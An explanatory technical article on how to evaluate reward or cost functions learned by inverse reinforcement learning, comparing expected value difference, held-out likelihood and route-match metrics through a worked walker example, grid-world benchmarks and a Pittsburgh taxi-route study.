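# Judging a learned reward or cost function when the true one is unknown

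## Learned reward functions and why they are hard to check

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from records of what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or whole path, with higher numbers for whatever the agent prefers. People who plan routes and robot motions more often use the term cost function, which is a reward function with its sign reversed. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the applications into two groups. Some teach a machine to act on an expert's preferences, as when engineers used recordings of a skilled pilot to train a model helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Others predict what somebody else will do, such as which roads a taxi driver will take. Both uses require someone to judge whether the learned function is good, but outside a simulation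 there is usually no correct function to compare it with.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions that follow one another. At each moment the agent is in a state (say, a position on a map) and takes an action (say, a step north). A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the move from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The total over a path, its return, is

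G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value is its average return, and an optimal policy has the highest value. A planner is any algorithm that turns a reward or cost function into a policy or a path.

The example used throughout is a walker crossing a field to a goal 8 m away. Route M is straight and 8 m long, with 6 m of mud. Route N makes a rectangular detour 2 m to the north, crosses a bridge and is 12 m long. Route S makes a rectangular detour 2.5 m to the south and is 13 m long. The walker's true cost is 1 for every metre plus 1 more for every muddy metre, with no discounting. N costs 12, S costs 13 and M costs 8 + 6 = 14, so a planner with this cost function returns N.

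IRL works in the opposite direction, starting from demonstrations (recorded paths or sequences of actions) and a description of the environment, and looking for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes alone. A robot that copies the expert's turns has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. If it instead learns a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. They write that most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function and finding the policy that does best under it, until both converge.

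What it means to "explain" a demonstration depends on a behaviour model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. The simplest assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. People don't, and the walker will sometimes go through the mud. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what became a standard way of allowing for this. In their maximum entropy model the probability of a path ζ is

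P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and every extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. For the walker, costs of 12, 13 and 14 give probabilities of 0.67 for N, 0.24 for S and 0.09 for M.

The name comes from the derivation. Ziebart and colleagues describe each path by its features, such as metres walked and muddy metres, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. The formula above gives the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it favours some paths over others only as far as those averages require. Fitting chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope to follow is the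 average features of the demonstrations minus the average features under the model. If the demonstrated walks contain less mud than the model predicts, the penalty for mud increases. At the optimum, the two averages are equal. This method is exact when each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, which makes the result approximate.

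Other behaviour models make different predictions from the same reward. The Boltzmann-rational model, a common alternative, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the best return that can follow it. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model gives each road a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate road gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

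Nobody believes that either model describes people exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much this matters for three standard assumptions: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a step-by-step version of maximum entropy that handles random outcomes properly. They found that all three tolerate some kinds of error, but proved that even a mildly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a problem because behavioural research suggests that people do not discount the future by a constant factor.

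### What the data can pin down

Even if the behaviour model is right and demonstrations are unlimited, many reward functions will fit equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether the data could single out one reward function or only a set of them. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an IRL method that assumes only optimal behaviour can never rule it out. (The maximum entropy model can, because it predicts that with zero reward the walker takes each route a third of the time.) Subtler changes to the reward also can't be ruled out by assuming only optimal behaviour, because they leave the best policy unchanged.

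Positive scaling is the easiest of these to see. Doubling the walker's costs gives 24, 26 and 28, and N still has the lowest cost. But under the maximum entropy formula, doubling the costs raises N's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, so the predictions depend on the scale if the model fixes the noise level. If the noise level is also unknown, a larger reward with proportionally more noise gives the same predictions as a smaller reward with less.

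Adding a constant to a reward function can change which policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi remark that optimal policies stay the same under any affine transformation (scaling plus a constant), which is true of the endless tasks in which they define IRL but not of many tasks that end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that a constant added to every step is harmless if all the paths from any given state have the same length. The walker's routes differ in length, so adding 1 to the cost of every metre brings the totals to 24 for N, 26 for S and 22 for M, and the muddy route becomes the best one. Adding the same constant once to each whole walk would change nothing. The sign of a constant can matter as much as its size. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for IRL and imitation algorithms, includes one in which the agent can shuttle between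 two states until time runs out or move to a third state and end the episode. The agent should keep going if every reward is +1 and stop at once if every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping will therefore do very badly in the first version and very well in the second, whatever it has learned.

The most important change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

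R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each move now earns a bonus for the potential of the state it reaches and pays for the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path of n steps the new return G′ is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]
  = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end of a path cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is zero wherever a path can end, the totals of all paths from the same start change by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their order stays the same.

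Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such a change preserves the optimal policy. They were studying bonuses that speed up learning and why these go wrong. In lecture slides with the same title, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for each move and +100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction gets a bonus of 3, a move forward gives +2 and a move back gives −1. The pair gives +1, so the bicycle gets more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Earlier researchers had seen this problem in a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 m radius around its starting point. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 per state, a move forward still gives +2 but a move back gives −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

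The requirement about where paths end is easy to break in practice. Researchers often limit the length of training episodes, so an episode may stop in a state whose potential is not zero. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then differs from path to path, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this can change the best policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than positive scaling and potential shaping may change which policy is optimal. In a single known environment, other changes can be safe. A charge of 10 per muddy metre would bring M to 68 and leave N the best route, though this is neither a rescaling nor a shaping of the true cost. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave various kinds of data the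 same, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal agent are consistent with many reward functions, because they show which actions are best but not by how much. Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy demonstrators reveal more, since the frequency of a mistake indicates its cost.

Even a perfectly known policy leaves part of the reward undetermined, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries, but a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, so in a grid of 100 cells with four moves, 100 numbers can be chosen at will. These free numbers are the values of the states. The policy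 shows only how the actions' totals compare, and each total combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also fixed only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to moves that the demonstrator has no chance of making.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not resolve this ambiguity, but different data can. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Preferences between pieces of behaviour can also help, but how much they reveal depends on which pieces people compare. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons determine the reward completely, except for impossible moves, if the path fragments can be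 any length, including a single move compared with no move at all. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot detect an added constant, because it adds the same amount to both sides. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports this problem, which appeared "dramatically" in the paper's own experiments.

All this rules out checking a learned reward by comparing it with the true one number by number, even in a simulation where the true numbers are available. Two reward functions can have very different values and still be equivalent. Arora and Doshi note that two functions can also agree almost everywhere and yet produce very different behaviour because of the few places where they disagree. Counting the states in which two policies differ is not much better, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing the policies'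 values under the true reward, but concede that this works only when the true reward is known.

### Three claims about a learned reward

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended use. So it matters whether an evaluator wants to claim that the learned reward predicts what the demonstrator will do, that a planner optimising it will behave well, or that it is what the demonstrator actually values. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

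Prediction is the easiest to achieve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a recipe that always fits perfectly under the maximum entropy model, which is to use the logarithm of each observed action's probability as its reward. Suppose the walker takes N, S and M on 70%, 20% and 10% of walks. Costs of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, which are minus the logarithms of those shares, reproduce the shares exactly. But these costs don't account for distance or mud. When the field dries out and the true cost of M falls to 8, the walker will almost always go straight across, while the recipe's costs will still favour the northern detour. The paper summarises the problem as "policy fit alone does not imply reward recovery". Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances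 do, so a model of the old decisions is a poor guide to the new ones.

The recipe is more legitimate than it looks, however. The same paper proves that while the transition function and the discount factor stay fixed, any reward that fits in this way gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The walker example roughly matches this result, since the recipe puts S 1.25 above N and M 1.95 above N, where the true gaps are 1 and 2. A perfect fit under a correct behaviour model would therefore be enough for choosing a policy in the same environment, but the problem is that this depends mostly on the behaviour model being correct.

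A reward can also produce good behaviour while predicting people's choices badly. If N has a cost of 0 and the other two routes, S and M, each have a cost of 100, a planner will pick the best route every time. The same function implies that nobody ever takes S or M, but people take one of them on three walks in ten.

The claim that a learned reward captures someone's values is the hardest to support. Skalse and Abate observe that someone who uses IRL to imitate an agent need not care whether the inferred preferences match the agent's intentions, whereas for someone who wants to understand the agent's motives, that match is all that matters. The behaviour model is decisive for understanding motives, because a method can mistake a wrong belief or a bad habit for a preference. If a walker goes south because she does not know that the bridge exists, an IRL method that assumes full knowledge will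 infer that she dislikes bridges. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that wrong assumptions about which options the demonstrator was considering can be catastrophic in some cases. Conversely, the true reward will predict poorly when combined with the wrong noise level, so a bad prediction score does not prove that the reward is wrong.

The common metrics match these claims only loosely. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable held-out demonstrations are under the model, which is relevant to prediction. Expected value difference (EVD) is the true value lost by planning with the learned reward, so it relates to good behaviour. The modified Hausdorff distance (MHD) measures how far a planned path is from a demonstrated one and relates somewhat to both.

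### Three candidate costs for the walker

To see how such metrics can give different results, suppose that three IRL methods have each produced a cost function for the field. All three assign a cost of 1 per metre. Candidate A adds 3 per muddy metre, and Candidate B adds 0.5. Candidate C correctly adds 1 per muddy metre but wrongly adds 2 for crossing the bridge. The evaluator also has ten held-out walks, which none of the methods used in training: seven by N, two by S and one by M.

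| | N (12 m, bridge) | S (13 m) | M (8 m, 6 m of it mud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Candidate A | 12 | 13 | 26 |
| Candidate B | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Candidate C | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Held-out walks | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A planner returns N under candidate A, M under B and S under C. None of the candidates is equivalent to the true cost. The true costs of N, S and M rise in equal steps, and positive scaling, a flat fee per walk and potential shaping would all keep the steps equal, but in each candidate they are unequal. Potential shaping would also refund candidate C's bridge charge of 2 when the walker steps off the bridge, and C includes no refund. All three functions are therefore wrong in a way that could matter to somebody. Outside a simulation, the evaluator would have to discover this without the true costs in the first row of the table.

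## Value lost in simulated grid worlds

In a simulation, researchers can write the true reward function, hide it from the learning algorithm, and then use it to score the result. The usual score is expected value difference (EVD), which many papers call regret. It is the true value lost by planning with the learned reward.

### Computing the loss

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one, and let V(π; R) be the value of a policy π under the true reward, averaged over the states where the task can start. If π* is the best policy for R and π̂ is the best policy for R̂, then

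EVD = V(π*; R) − V(π̂; R)

Expected value difference (EVD) compares the values of π* and π̂ under the true reward, and uses the learned reward only to determine π̂. Multiplying the learned reward by a positive constant or adding potential shaping doesn't change π̂, so EVD stays the same. EVD is never negative, because no policy has a higher true value than π*.

In a small grid world a computer can do the whole calculation almost exactly. It can find π̂ by value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

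V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R̂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where P is the transition function and the sum runs over the possible next states. Each sweep takes one more future step into account. Once the values stop changing, π̂ is the policy that picks the maximising action in each state. The computer then keeps π̂ fixed, replaces R̂ by R and solves

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π̂(s)) [R(s, π̂(s), s′) + γV(s′)]

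Finding the value of π̂ under R means solving one linear equation per state. The equations have no maximum because π̂ already determines the actions. Running value iteration again, this time with R, gives the value of π*. The loss from each start state is the value of π* minus the value of π̂, and the EVD is the average of these losses.

Candidate A leads the walker to N, the best route, and loses 0. C leads to S and loses 1, and B leads to M and loses 2. EVD therefore ranks the candidates A, C, B, and gives A a perfect score even though A sets the cost of mud at three times its true value.

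### Objectworld and Binaryworld

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced EVD and a test world called Objectworld, a grid of 32 × 32 cells in which the agent can step in four directions or stay where it is. Each action has a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different, random direction. Objects with an inner and an outer colour are scattered over the grid. The true reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and also within 2 cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. The learning algorithm receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of every inner and outer colour, and must learn that only two of these distances matter.

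This is hard for a method that writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, because being close to colour 1 is good or bad depending on where colour 2 is. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tests that are difficult for linear methods, to show the advantage of a nonlinear one. Their method fits the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes states with similar features have similar rewards. They gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps. With 16 or more demonstrations (16 give only 128 recorded steps in a world of 1,024 cells), the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse.

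Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network for the reward instead. On Objectworld, the Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network caught up as their number grew. They then built a second test, Binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The true reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible patterns, 126 earn a positive reward and 126 a negative one, and recolouring a single cell can change the reward from positive to negative, so similar features don't imply similar rewards.

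Here the network did clearly better. The Gaussian process got the reward right for some of the patterns it had seen in demonstrations but was inaccurate for the others, and it needed many more demonstrations to do well. A third method, which builds rewards from logical combinations of features, did surprisingly badly. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that it would have needed a separate combination for each of the 512 patterns. So the ranking of the methods depended a good deal on the kind of true reward the researchers chose.

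How the demonstrations are generated also matters. Wulfmeier and colleagues sampled theirs from the optimal policy but made 30% of the actions random. In the Objectworld of Levine and colleagues, the 30% randomness was in how the environment responded to actions, and the demonstrator's own mistakes followed the maximum entropy model. Both their Gaussian process method and linear maximum entropy IRL assume exactly this model, so the experiment tested whether a method finds the reward when its behaviour model is right, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

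Levine and colleagues partly filled this gap with a driving simulator. They told people to drive as fast as possible on a three-lane highway, but not to exceed twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Because the researchers had set the task, they knew the true reward for the human demonstrations, provided the drivers were trying to follow the instructions. The Gaussian process did about as well with the human drivers as with artificial ones.

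Both papers also scored the learned rewards on newly generated maps. A reward that is a rule about features needs no further learning on a new map. The computer applies the rule to the new cells, solves for the best policy and calculates EVD as before. Levine and colleagues used four new maps for each test and repeated every test eight times. They expected a method that relied on the wrong features to do badly on new maps, even if it did well on the training map. Their results with artificial drivers fit this expectation. With features in discrete form, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than older methods on the original highways but far better on new ones, because the older methods had learned rewards that were adequate for one stretch of road without finding the underlying rule.

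### Later uses of the score

Objectworld is still in use, though both worlds are old and small by current standards. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) tested a new form of reward function on a 32 × 32 Objectworld with 50 objects, using four new maps and 16 repeats per condition. In their method, a state's reward depends on the distance between its features and a learned point in a curved space. The most strongly curved version had the lowest EVD as the number of demonstrations increased, on both the training maps and the new ones.

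They calculated EVD in two ways, with the best deterministic policy for each learned reward and with a stochastic policy that usually but not always takes the better actions. Levine and colleagues had used only deterministic policies, because stochastic ones would unfairly penalise methods not designed around the maximum entropy model. With stochastic policies, EVD also partly measures how strongly the learned reward makes the agent favour the actions it rates best. Suppose the walker picks routes with maximum entropy probabilities instead of always taking the cheapest. Under the true cost function she still goes through the mud 9% of the time, and her average true cost is 12.42. Under candidate A she practically never does, and her average true cost is 12.27. A therefore scores −0.16, a better score than the true cost function gets, even though A is wrong. (C scores 0.58 and B scores 1.00.)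 Doubling the true cost doesn't change which route is cheapest, yet it gives a score of −0.28.

Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, chose stochastic policies because their method assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They trained it on 1.7 million Objectworld moves. The version for a fully known environment reached an expected value difference (EVD) of 0.09 and a version that learns from samples reached 1.47, compared with 11.58 and 4.33 for two variants of linear maximum entropy IRL. The gap is large, but the action frequencies in the data exactly matched the assumed Boltzmann model, and a linear method cannot represent the true reward.

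It is also hard to tell how bad an EVD of 4.33 is. EVD has the units of the true reward, so multiplying that reward by ten multiplies every score by ten. For the walker, the units are meaningful, since a loss of 2 is as bad as two extra metres of dry ground. In Objectworld they are arbitrary, so a score means little unless it is compared with the value of the best policy or a random one. Scores can't be compared across papers that use different reward sizes or discount factors.

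### What a low score leaves open

EVD measures how much value is lost by using the learned reward in a particular environment, and it ignores errors that have no consequences there. This is often what an engineer wants to know. However, calculating it requires the true reward. Rusu and colleagues also applied their method to 26 recorded paths of visitors in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Nobody knows a museum visitor's true reward, so they could not calculate EVD and instead measured the distance between simulated and real paths. Some methods can put an upper bound on the loss without knowing the true reward, but they need additional assumptions.

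Even in a simulation, an EVD of zero is weak evidence that the reward is correct. If the other learned costs are correct, any cost above 0.67 per muddy metre gives N a lower total cost than M, so 0.7, 1, 3 and 1,000 all give an EVD of 0. Any cost below 0.67 gives an EVD of 2. The EVD therefore depends only on which side of 0.67 the learned cost falls. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, the EVD depends on how the planner breaks ties.

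In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) present a method that produces a probability distribution over reward functions. In a 5 × 5 grid with a single rewarded corner, the average of that distribution would lead an agent to the correct corner, but it assigns wrong rewards to some of the other cells. In a simulated sepsis treatment task, they measured EVD for different numbers of demonstrations and took lower values as a sign that the distribution was more concentrated on the true reward. The grid result is a good reason to doubt that inference, since rewards can be wrong in many places without changing where the agent goes.

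Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) explain in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why learning a reward and learning to behave well can require different data. Once demonstrations show that one action is worse than another in some state, an agent that only needs to act well can stop collecting data there, but learning the reward still requires finding out how much worse the action is.

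A low EVD also applies only to the environment where it was measured. If the field dries until only 3 m of mud are left on the straight route, M becomes the best route at a true cost of 11. Under B and C, the walker now takes M and loses nothing. Under A, which had the perfect score before the field dried, she still takes the bridge and loses 1, so A is now the worst candidate.

The choice of start states can hide errors within a single environment. Bajgar and colleagues define regret for each start state, then average it, weighting each state by the probability of starting there. Suppose half of all walks begin beyond the mud and the bridge, with only dry ground ahead. All three candidates choose correctly from there, so B's EVD falls from 2 to 1 and C's from 1 to 0.5, although neither cost function has improved. Similarly, a reward that causes a disaster from one rare start state can have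 a low average regret.

Bajgar and colleagues get around this by looking at single decisions. Their "immediate regret" is the value lost by taking the policy's action in a state and acting optimally ever after. If it is below ε(1 − γ) in every state, the total loss from any start is below

ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, keeping the total loss below 1 requires keeping the loss from each decision below 0.1. This standard is much stricter than a low average, and it applies wherever the agent starts.

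### Retraining a policy to score a reward

Value iteration needs a list of all the states, which doesn't exist for a simulated robot whose joints can take any angle. For such tasks, researchers usually freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it by reinforcement learning (improvement through trial and error) and report the policy's average return under the true reward. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, did this for four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) used the procedure to check a form of adversarial IRL, in which a reward function and a policy are trained against each other. The policy from that training might be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the paper trained separate agents on the finished reward, with ten runs for each algorithm.

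*IR³* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It recovers a reward from a model trained on a known one, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the recovered reward. This second step is useful because a recovered reward may agree with the known one on average but differ where it most affects training. Under the known reward, the new model scored 0.06 to 0.26 below the original trained model and achieved 96–99% of its improvement. This gap is not quite EVD, because it is measured against another trained model instead of the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a language model.

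All these tests share a problem, which is that a poor return may be the fault of the reward or of the training. Let π_R be the policy that results from training on the true reward and π_L the one that results from training on the learned reward. The measured gap is then

V(π_R; R) − V(π_L; R) = EVD + [V(π̂; R) − V(π_L; R)] − [V(π*; R) − V(π_R; R)]

The first bracket is the true value lost because training did not find the best policy for the learned reward. It can be negative, since an agent that fails to optimise a bad reward may behave better than one that succeeds. The second bracket is the corresponding loss for the agent trained on the true reward. The gap measures the quality of the learned reward only if the brackets are small or happen to cancel.

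Errors in training or measurement are not always small. *GRACE* (2025), which uses language models to recover rewards, compares several methods with an agent trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, that agent had an average return of 6455 ± 302, while two adversarial methods given 200 demonstrations had 6521 ± 337 and 6512 ± 291. These differences are well within the spread, so they don't show that either method is better than the true reward. But the real expected value difference (EVD) can't be negative, so a measured gap of −66 means that the errors are at least as large as whatever value the method lost through a bad reward.

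Besides luck, the result can depend on how easy a reward is to learn from. Kalweit and colleagues trained a driving agent on the true reward and found that it did much worse than the agent from their IRL method after the same number of iterations. They suggest that their learned reward is easier to learn from because it already contains information about the long-term consequences of each action. Potential shaping can have the same effect. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same EVD, but an agent may learn faster from one, which will then look better after a fixed amount of training. Park also reports the number of steps needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance, which depends even more directly on how easy the reward is to learn from.

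These objections to EVD don't apply to the original grid worlds, because Levine and colleagues scored the optimal policy for each learned reward rather than whatever policy a training run produced. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps make the error at least 37,000 times smaller. Both brackets are then almost zero, and what remains is due to the reward. Stopping the computation early can leave a little error, which is how Kalweit and colleagues explain their method's remaining 0.09.

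The reply only works where an exact solver can run. Elsewhere, researchers can use the same algorithm and the same amount of training for every reward, also train an agent on the true reward, and repeat each run many times. Repeating runs averages out luck but doesn't remove the advantage of a reward that is easy to learn from.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, show how much can depend on the optimiser. They learned rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, on a map of 14,206 cells. There is no true reward for these ships, so the team counted how often a newly trained agent reached its destination. An agent trained on a reward from adversarial IRL did so on 59% of voyages. When the team instead applied a form of value iteration to the same reward, the routes were 947 km away from the real ones, compared with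 45.6 km for a simple linear reward. The two results don't contradict each other, because an agent can reach a port without following a realistic route. But the retraining test alone would have given little reason to suspect that anything was wrong with the routes.

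## Held-out likelihood on drivers' route choices

Nobody knows a taxi driver's true reward function, so researchers who model route choice can't calculate expected value difference (EVD). They do have thousands or even millions of recorded trips, so they keep some out of training and check how probable the learned model makes the routes drivers took on those trips. The usual score is negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better.

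### Scoring whole routes and single turns

For n held-out paths ζ₁, …, ζₙ, the average NLL per path is

NLL = −(1/n) [log P(ζ₁) + … + log P(ζₙ)]

A path with probability 1 adds 0 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a path with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a single path with probability 0 makes the NLL infinite. In the maximum entropy model, each path adds its cost plus log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all available paths. A cost function therefore gets a low NLL if it assigns the recorded paths low costs compared with the alternatives.

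Some papers instead score single actions, using −log π(a | s) for each recorded turn. If every action has one certain outcome, a path's probability is the product of its actions' probabilities, so the NLLs of the turns add up to the NLL of the path. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, show how this works in the maximum entropy model. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(R) over all paths from s to the destination, with V = 0 at the destination itself. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

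π(a | s) = exp[R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]

Along a path, every V between the start and the end cancels, just as the potentials do in potential shaping. The path's probability is therefore exp[R(ζ) − V(s₀)], which is the maximum entropy formula, since V(s₀) is log Z. Transport researchers call this model recursive logit and usually fit it by maximising the likelihood of observed paths, as *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes. Because NLL is often both the training objective and the test score, the model should be tested on trips that were not used in training.

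Two NLLs are comparable only if they come from the same trips, the same set of actions and the same list of alternatives. An average per turn depends on how the map divides the roads. A move with no alternative has probability 1 and adds nothing to the total, so splitting a road into more segments on the map lowers the average without improving any prediction. The list of alternatives matters because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the walker's field had a fourth route with a cost of 13, the true cost function would give N a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.67, and its NLL on the same ten walks would rise from 0.81 to 1.03.

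### The walker's ten walks

Under the true costs, a walk by N has an NLL of 0.41, a walk by S 1.41 and a walk by M 2.41. The average over seven walks by N, two by S and one by M is 0.81. The same calculation gives 1.35 for candidate C, 1.51 for B and 1.91 for A. EVD ranked A first, then C, then B. NLL ranks A last, even though A is the only candidate that loses no value.

A single walk causes most of A's bad score. A gives the muddy route a cost of 26, and so a probability of about six in ten million, which means the one walk through the mud adds 14.3 to the total of 19.1. On every other walk, A does better than the true cost function by 0.09 because it gives the muddy route almost no probability, so it would have scored better overall if nobody had crossed the mud. A walker who follows the true costs has a 39% chance of avoiding the mud on all ten walks, so a test set this small will often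 favour the wrong function.

A's score also depends on its scale. Multiplying all of A's costs by one fifth leaves N as the lowest-cost route but reduces the predicted probability that the walker will take it, and the NLL falls to 0.95. At the best scale, about one eighth, the NLL is 0.92. Both scores are better than the 1.10 (log 3) from guessing uniformly among the three routes, so A is a useful predictor once rescaled.

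Rescaling doesn't help B and C. If all costs are multiplied by a positive number β, then

NLL ≥ log 3 + β × (average cost of the held-out walks − average cost of the three routes)

Under B, the held-out walks have an average cost of 12.1, while the three routes average 12. Under C, the averages are 13.8 and 13.7. The walker seems to prefer routes with slightly higher costs under both candidates, so neither candidate can beat uniform guessing at any positive scale.

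| | NLL with costs as learned | Lowest NLL at any positive scale | Held-out walks on the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.81 | 0.81 | 7 of 10 |
| Candidate A | 1.91 | 0.92 | 7 of 10 |
| Candidate B | 1.51 | 1.10 (as the scale nears zero) | 1 of 10 |
| Candidate C | 1.35 | 1.10 (as the scale nears zero) | 2 of 10 |

The last column is the route-match rate, the share of held-out trips on which the planner returns exactly the route taken. It doesn't depend on the cost function's scale, and it ranks the candidates in the same order as EVD. A and the true cost function get the same score, and neither can exceed 70%, because a planner that returns one route misses whenever the walker takes another.

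### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues reported both kinds of score in the study that introduced maximum entropy IRL. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and matched the GPS traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments. Of the roughly 13,000 trips this gave, they discarded about 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

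The reward was a weighted sum of 22 route features. These were the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind, from hard left to hard right. The same weights applied to all drivers and destinations.

They compared the result with three other models. The first predicts the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, fits weights to make the demonstrated routes better than all others by a margin, and gives no probabilities. The third is the Boltzmann-rational model, for which they tested both the most probable route and the lowest-cost one, since these can differ.

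| | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model scored best on every measure, by statistically significant margins. But predicting the fastest route, which requires no demonstrations, matched 72% of the route distance, so learning from taxi drivers added only about six percentage points. The gap in log-probability looks larger, since a difference of 1.06 means that the maximum entropy model made the typical recorded route 2.9 times as probable as the Boltzmann-rational model did.

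Some of that gap may come from differences in the routes each model considered. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model within a smaller class of reasonably good paths to save time and limit loops. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns probabilities turn by turn, so unless they restricted it in the same way, it gave some probability to strange routes that the other model excluded. The paper also doesn't make clear which trips the log-probabilities describe, because its text refers to the training set and the caption of its results table refers to withheld paths. The route-match figures don't have these problems, and the same model does better on them, but by a smaller margin.

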